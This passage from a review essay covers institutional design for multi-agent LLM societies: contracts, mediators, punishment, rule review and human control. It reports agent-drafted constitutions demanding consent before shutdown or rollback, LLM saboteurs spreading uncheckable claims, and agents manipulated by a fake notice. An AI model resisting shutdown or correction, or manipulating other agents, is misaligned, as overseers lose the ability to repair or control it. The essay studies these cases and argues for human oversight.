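Enforcing a bad rule can do more harm than leaving it unenforced. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) let agents in a fishery negotiate contracts. Unenforced contracts raised the total catch by about 30 units. When software enforced the contracts, the catch fell by about 28 units if the fish regrew predictably and did not clearly change if regrowth was random. The agents had set their limits far too low, and enforcement held them to those limits. Designers should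 therefore test a rule in simulation before letting software impose it.

### Punishing, preventing or repairing

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared eight arrangements in a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. Each agent makes one of three goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gains 3 from every unit it consumes of the other two, so it has to trade. In any trade, it can take the other agent's goods and deliver nothing. From round 51, the researchers also added programs that always cheat, reaching 16 by the end.

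The table shows average earnings per honest agent:

| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50 (no cheating programs) | Rounds 151–200 (16 cheating programs) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to change trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance graph | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
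| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paid punishment | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The agents proposed designs for the mediator and voted on them at the start. For each trade, each agent then decided whether to use the mediator. If both sides did, the software carried out the exchange and neither could cheat. This happened in about 58% of trades.

In the market with paid punishment, an agent could spend 1 unit to take 3 from another. Ng and Shen think this market came last because every agent left the punishing to others. But if nobody had punished, it should have done about as well as the market with messages only, and it earned 40% less even before the cheating programs arrived. The agents may have punished each other too much, as the high-effort o3-mini agents did in the sanctions experiment, or traded less for fear of being punished.

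Contracts worked well for Tewolde and colleagues but badly in this market, probably because the agents had to negotiate a separate contract for each trade. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only exchange messages. A safeguard that takes several steps every time can do more harm than the cheating it prevents.

Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so small differences mean little. When they later replaced the cheating programs with LLM saboteurs, the first version of the saboteurs raised honest agents' earnings by 14%. They suggest that these clumsy saboteurs served as extra trading partners, but the increase could also be chance. If chance can change earnings that much, the mediator's 15% lead over free choice of partners is uncertain, but its lead over paid punishment is far too large to explain this way. The most effective of six sabotage strategies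 mixed facts about past trades with claims about motives that nobody could check. It cut earnings under the mediator by 13%.

The governance graph produced the most equal earnings of the eight, but earnings were only slightly higher than with messages alone. A designer who cares about the worst-off agent might prefer the graph to the mediator.

A mediator can only guarantee what it handles. It can hold two goods until both have arrived, but it can't guarantee that an agent has checked a piece of work carefully. If the harm has already happened, reversing it may be better than punishing the offender. *Restitution Over Deterrence* studied a fishery where a majority vote returned an outsider's catch to the lake. Returning the catch late, or expelling the outsider instead, worked less well. A likely reason is that fish left in the lake reproduce. If an outsider takes all 100 fish, expelling it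 leaves the lake empty, while returning the catch at once restores the stock before the next round.

Two Claude models partly restrained the outsider just by talking to it. Persuasion takes less effort than a vote, but it depends on the outsider's willingness to listen. Restitution cannot repair every harm, because nobody can take back a leaked password or restore a deleted file that had no backup.

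### When should a group review its rules?

A structure that works well for one model can work badly for another. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* tested seven historical structures, plus one agent working alone, on two sets of tasks. Some of the structures are chains, in which each agent passes its work to the next. The Tang structure, modelled on a Chinese dynasty, adds a reviewer that can send a plan back before six "ministries" carry it out. In the Edo structure, modelled on Japan under the shoguns, a coordinator divides the work among four agents working in parallel.

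These are some of the scores, in per cent. The first figure covers 23 short tasks and the second 104 longer ones:

| Structure | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 31.1 / 45.0 | 21.7 / 47.3 | 63.8 / 20.0 |
| Qin-Han chain | 79.5 / 49.8 | 30.2 / 55.0 | 65.3 / 25.4 |
| Mongol chain | 59.3 / 46.7 | 67.3 / 51.4 | 46.3 / 23.6 |
| Tang review | 88.2 / 44.9 | 21.6 / 49.5 | 27.2 / 21.9 |
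| Edo domains | 83.7 / 42.6 | 12.3 / 47.8 | 87.7 / 16.7 |

On the short tasks, the best and worst arrangements differed by 57 to 61 points, depending on the model. For MiniMax, the worst arrangement was the single agent, and the seven group structures differed by up to 45 points. Tang was the best structure for MiniMax and the worst for Gemini. With Kimi, Tang's reviewer rejected plans up to 15 times in a row, and 18 of the 23 tasks ran out of steps.

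The researchers conclude that groups should be able to select a new structure as conditions change, though they did not test this. On the short tasks, choosing the best structure for each model gives an average of 81%, compared with 61% for the Edo structure, the best single structure for all three. On the longer tasks, the Qin-Han chain was the best or within half a point of the best for every model, so choosing separately for each model would have gained almost nothing. The 20-point gain on the short tasks is probably an overestimate, because the same single runs were used to pick the best structures and to score them.

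The results support retesting whenever the model or the type of task changes. They provide less evidence about reviews at fixed intervals, because nothing in the experiment changed over time.

Regular reviews are justified because agents seldom reopen a rule unprompted. In the fishery with contracts, Huang and colleagues found that agents renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds where their enforced contract was provably inefficient. Strict emergency limits stayed in force after the emergency passed.

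Designers can choose among several ways of bringing rules up for review:

| Device | If nobody acts | Tested on LLM agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Review at fixed intervals | The rule stays | Used, but not compared with having no review |
| Review after every incident | The rule stays | No |
| Expiry after a long period, with a renewal vote | The rule lapses | No |
| A new vote every round | Depends on the design | Used, but not compared with lasting rules |
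| A high approval threshold | The rule stays | Used at 70% in the simulated towns, but not varied |
| Imposed rules that agents can amend | The rule stays | Used in the simulated towns, without a comparison group |

*Internal vs. External* prompted agents at each review to say whether any rules were unhelpful, and let them skip the review if the constitution was working well. An agent that skipped it because it wasn't interested would have had the same effect as one that approved of every rule.

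A rule with an expiry date ends unless members renew it. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, the mediator included an expiry date in a compromise on a temporary tax, but the study does not report what happened when the tax was due to end.

Expiry helps only when agents vote and distinguish good rules from bad ones, so it would probably work badly in some of the groups already studied. The GPT-5-mini agents in the simulated town never cast a vote, so they would have lost their whole constitution on the first expiry date. The Claude agents approved nearly every proposal, so they would probably have renewed everything, including their mistakes.

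Renewal votes can also remove a good rule by accident. If a rule has a 90% chance of passing each vote and the votes are independent, it has only a 59% chance of surviving five of them. That risk may be acceptable for a catch limit, but not for a ban on disabling the monitoring software.

Expiry dates suit rules that require members to give something up every round and that the group can easily restore. The designer also has to specify what applies after a rule lapses, since no catch limit may be worse than an outdated one. The designer should also vary whether agents vote on keeping the rule or on ending it, because the form of a ballot can change how they vote.

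A higher voting threshold for amendments filters out bad proposals only if voters decide independently, and copies of one model often don't.

### Who may amend, and what people keep

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* proposes two tiers of rules for agents that manage buildings. Agents can change the ordinary rules, such as tariffs and the permitted temperature range, within limits. A tenant's agent might, for example, widen the temperature range by up to one degree. The upper tier sets those limits and is harder to amend. A separate program with a physical model of the building checks what the agents do, so no agent polices itself. The paper is a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that the two tiers work.

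Shutdown and repair belong in the upper tier, under human control. Some of the constitutions in the drafting experiment by Ricaud and Galushko required an agent's consent before anyone could end it, rewrite its values or restore an earlier version of it. These clauses are weak evidence of what agents want, but they show what a group might pass if it could amend everything. Restoring an earlier version is one of the main ways to repair a faulty agent, and the fault itself could make the agent refuse.

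*Governance by Design* (2026) proposes that people also keep the right to obtain information, seek redress and overrule agents. Several groups with a stake in the system would have to agree to any amendment to the constitution, and every incident would trigger a review of it. Frequent minor incidents would then keep the constitution under constant review, so designers would have to define which incidents count.

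People can keep control without directing each agent. Asaria and colleagues run a research community of about ten thousand agents, in which a human "mayor" writes the calls for proposals, decides which labs to invite, sets up the review panel and fixes the budget. The mayor doesn't assign tasks. Lead agents choose what to propose, and three AI judges score the proposals. The mayor can control the budget without the agents' cooperation, as long as they can't get computing power elsewhere. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared this arrangement with others at the same cost.

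### Stable rules or adaptable ones?

Rules that agents can't easily change stop a group from voting its safeguards away. They also limit the damage when agents are manipulated or use their votes against other members. In Rehm's tests, Qwen agents approved an unnecessary removal after reading a fake official notice. In *LLM Economist*, two agents repeatedly elected each other to set the taxes.

But stability also preserves mistakes. The groups with imposed rules in *Internal vs. External* kept contributing after contributions had started to destroy value. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that even good incentives lose their effect as participants adapt to them, so institutions must change to keep working. The governance graph could become less effective in this way if firms learned its thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge the risk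 and leave the question of how to update such rules safely to future work.

The disagreement is partly about which error does more harm. An outdated catch limit loses the group some fish every round until somebody corrects the limit. But if the group votes to switch off its monitoring, it may be unable to find out that this was a mistake. So it makes sense to let agents amend rules whose effects people can see and reverse, and to require human approval for changes to other rules.

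That division leaves a problem, because safeguards need updating too. One solution is to separate a safeguard's aim from the way it works. The rule "Firms must not divide the market" can stay fixed for years, while each month people adjust the thresholds for detecting violations. The agents should not control those thresholds, since a generous enough one would cancel the ban without anyone repealing it. People can also make mistakes or set the thresholds in their own interest, so their changes should go into the same public log as the penalties.

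### Better rules or better agents?

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that agents which are each well aligned can still harm one another when they share resources. It therefore recommends that researchers test models together with the institutions they will work in. It says sanctions should be understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible, and it does not ask for more punishment. Other researchers would put more effort into the agents than into the rules.

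Tewolde and colleagues argue that training or prompting agents to be considerate works only if every developer and user does it, and that competition rewards those who don't. Contracts or mediators give even selfish agents a reason to cooperate. In the researchers' simulations of competition, where more successful agents spread, cooperation under these arrangements increased.

The case for better agents starts from what rules can't see. Suppose two agents share a software project, and a contract can check that each delivered its code but not how carefully it tested it. Careful testing costs an agent 3 and brings each of the two a benefit of 2. The agent that does it loses 1, although the pair gains 1, so a selfish agent skips it and the contract can't tell. Huang and colleagues describe a considerate agent as one that maximises

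own payoff + *λ* × total payoff

where *λ* measures how much it cares about the group. Testing changes this sum by −1 + *λ*, so the agent tests carefully if *λ* is above 1.

They also prove that no realistic set of rules can remove the loss from such blind spots. The proof assumes that under any set of rules, the best joint outcome is unstable among selfish agents in some situations. The loss follows almost directly from that assumption, so the practical question is how often it holds. The assumption fails if a contract's terms can depend on everything that matters.

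They tested the idea with five models in a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort. The table shows how often agents reached the best joint outcome:

| Agents' instructions | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

Huang and colleagues conclude from the top and bottom rows that agents need to be considerate by nature. The middle row weakens this conclusion, because agents with neither instruction rarely found the best outcome without a contract but usually did with one, even when nothing enforced it. The considerate agents were also instructed to pursue the outcome being measured, so their near-perfect scores mostly show that they followed instructions.

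Considerate agents are also vulnerable. A single selfish agent could make the fishery collapse, and it gained from doing so. A group that relies on good character therefore needs a way to check newcomers, which is itself an institution.

Han's results suggest that the right balance will shift as models improve. In his tests, a small model with well-organised shared information scored 58 points higher than one almost nine times its size, because the larger model never had all the clues in one place. But three other rules for organising information did not help Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could do the same work from the raw material. Designers can drop rules like these once a model no longer needs them. Rules that settle conflicts of interest are different, because a more capable agent with different goals may be better at getting around those rules.

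The two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Xuanqiang Angelo Huang and Zhijing Jin worked on both the position paper and *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. The poster for *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* also argues that people should have a say in the values of agents' institutions for as long as they bear the consequences, even if AI systems become able to design and run them.
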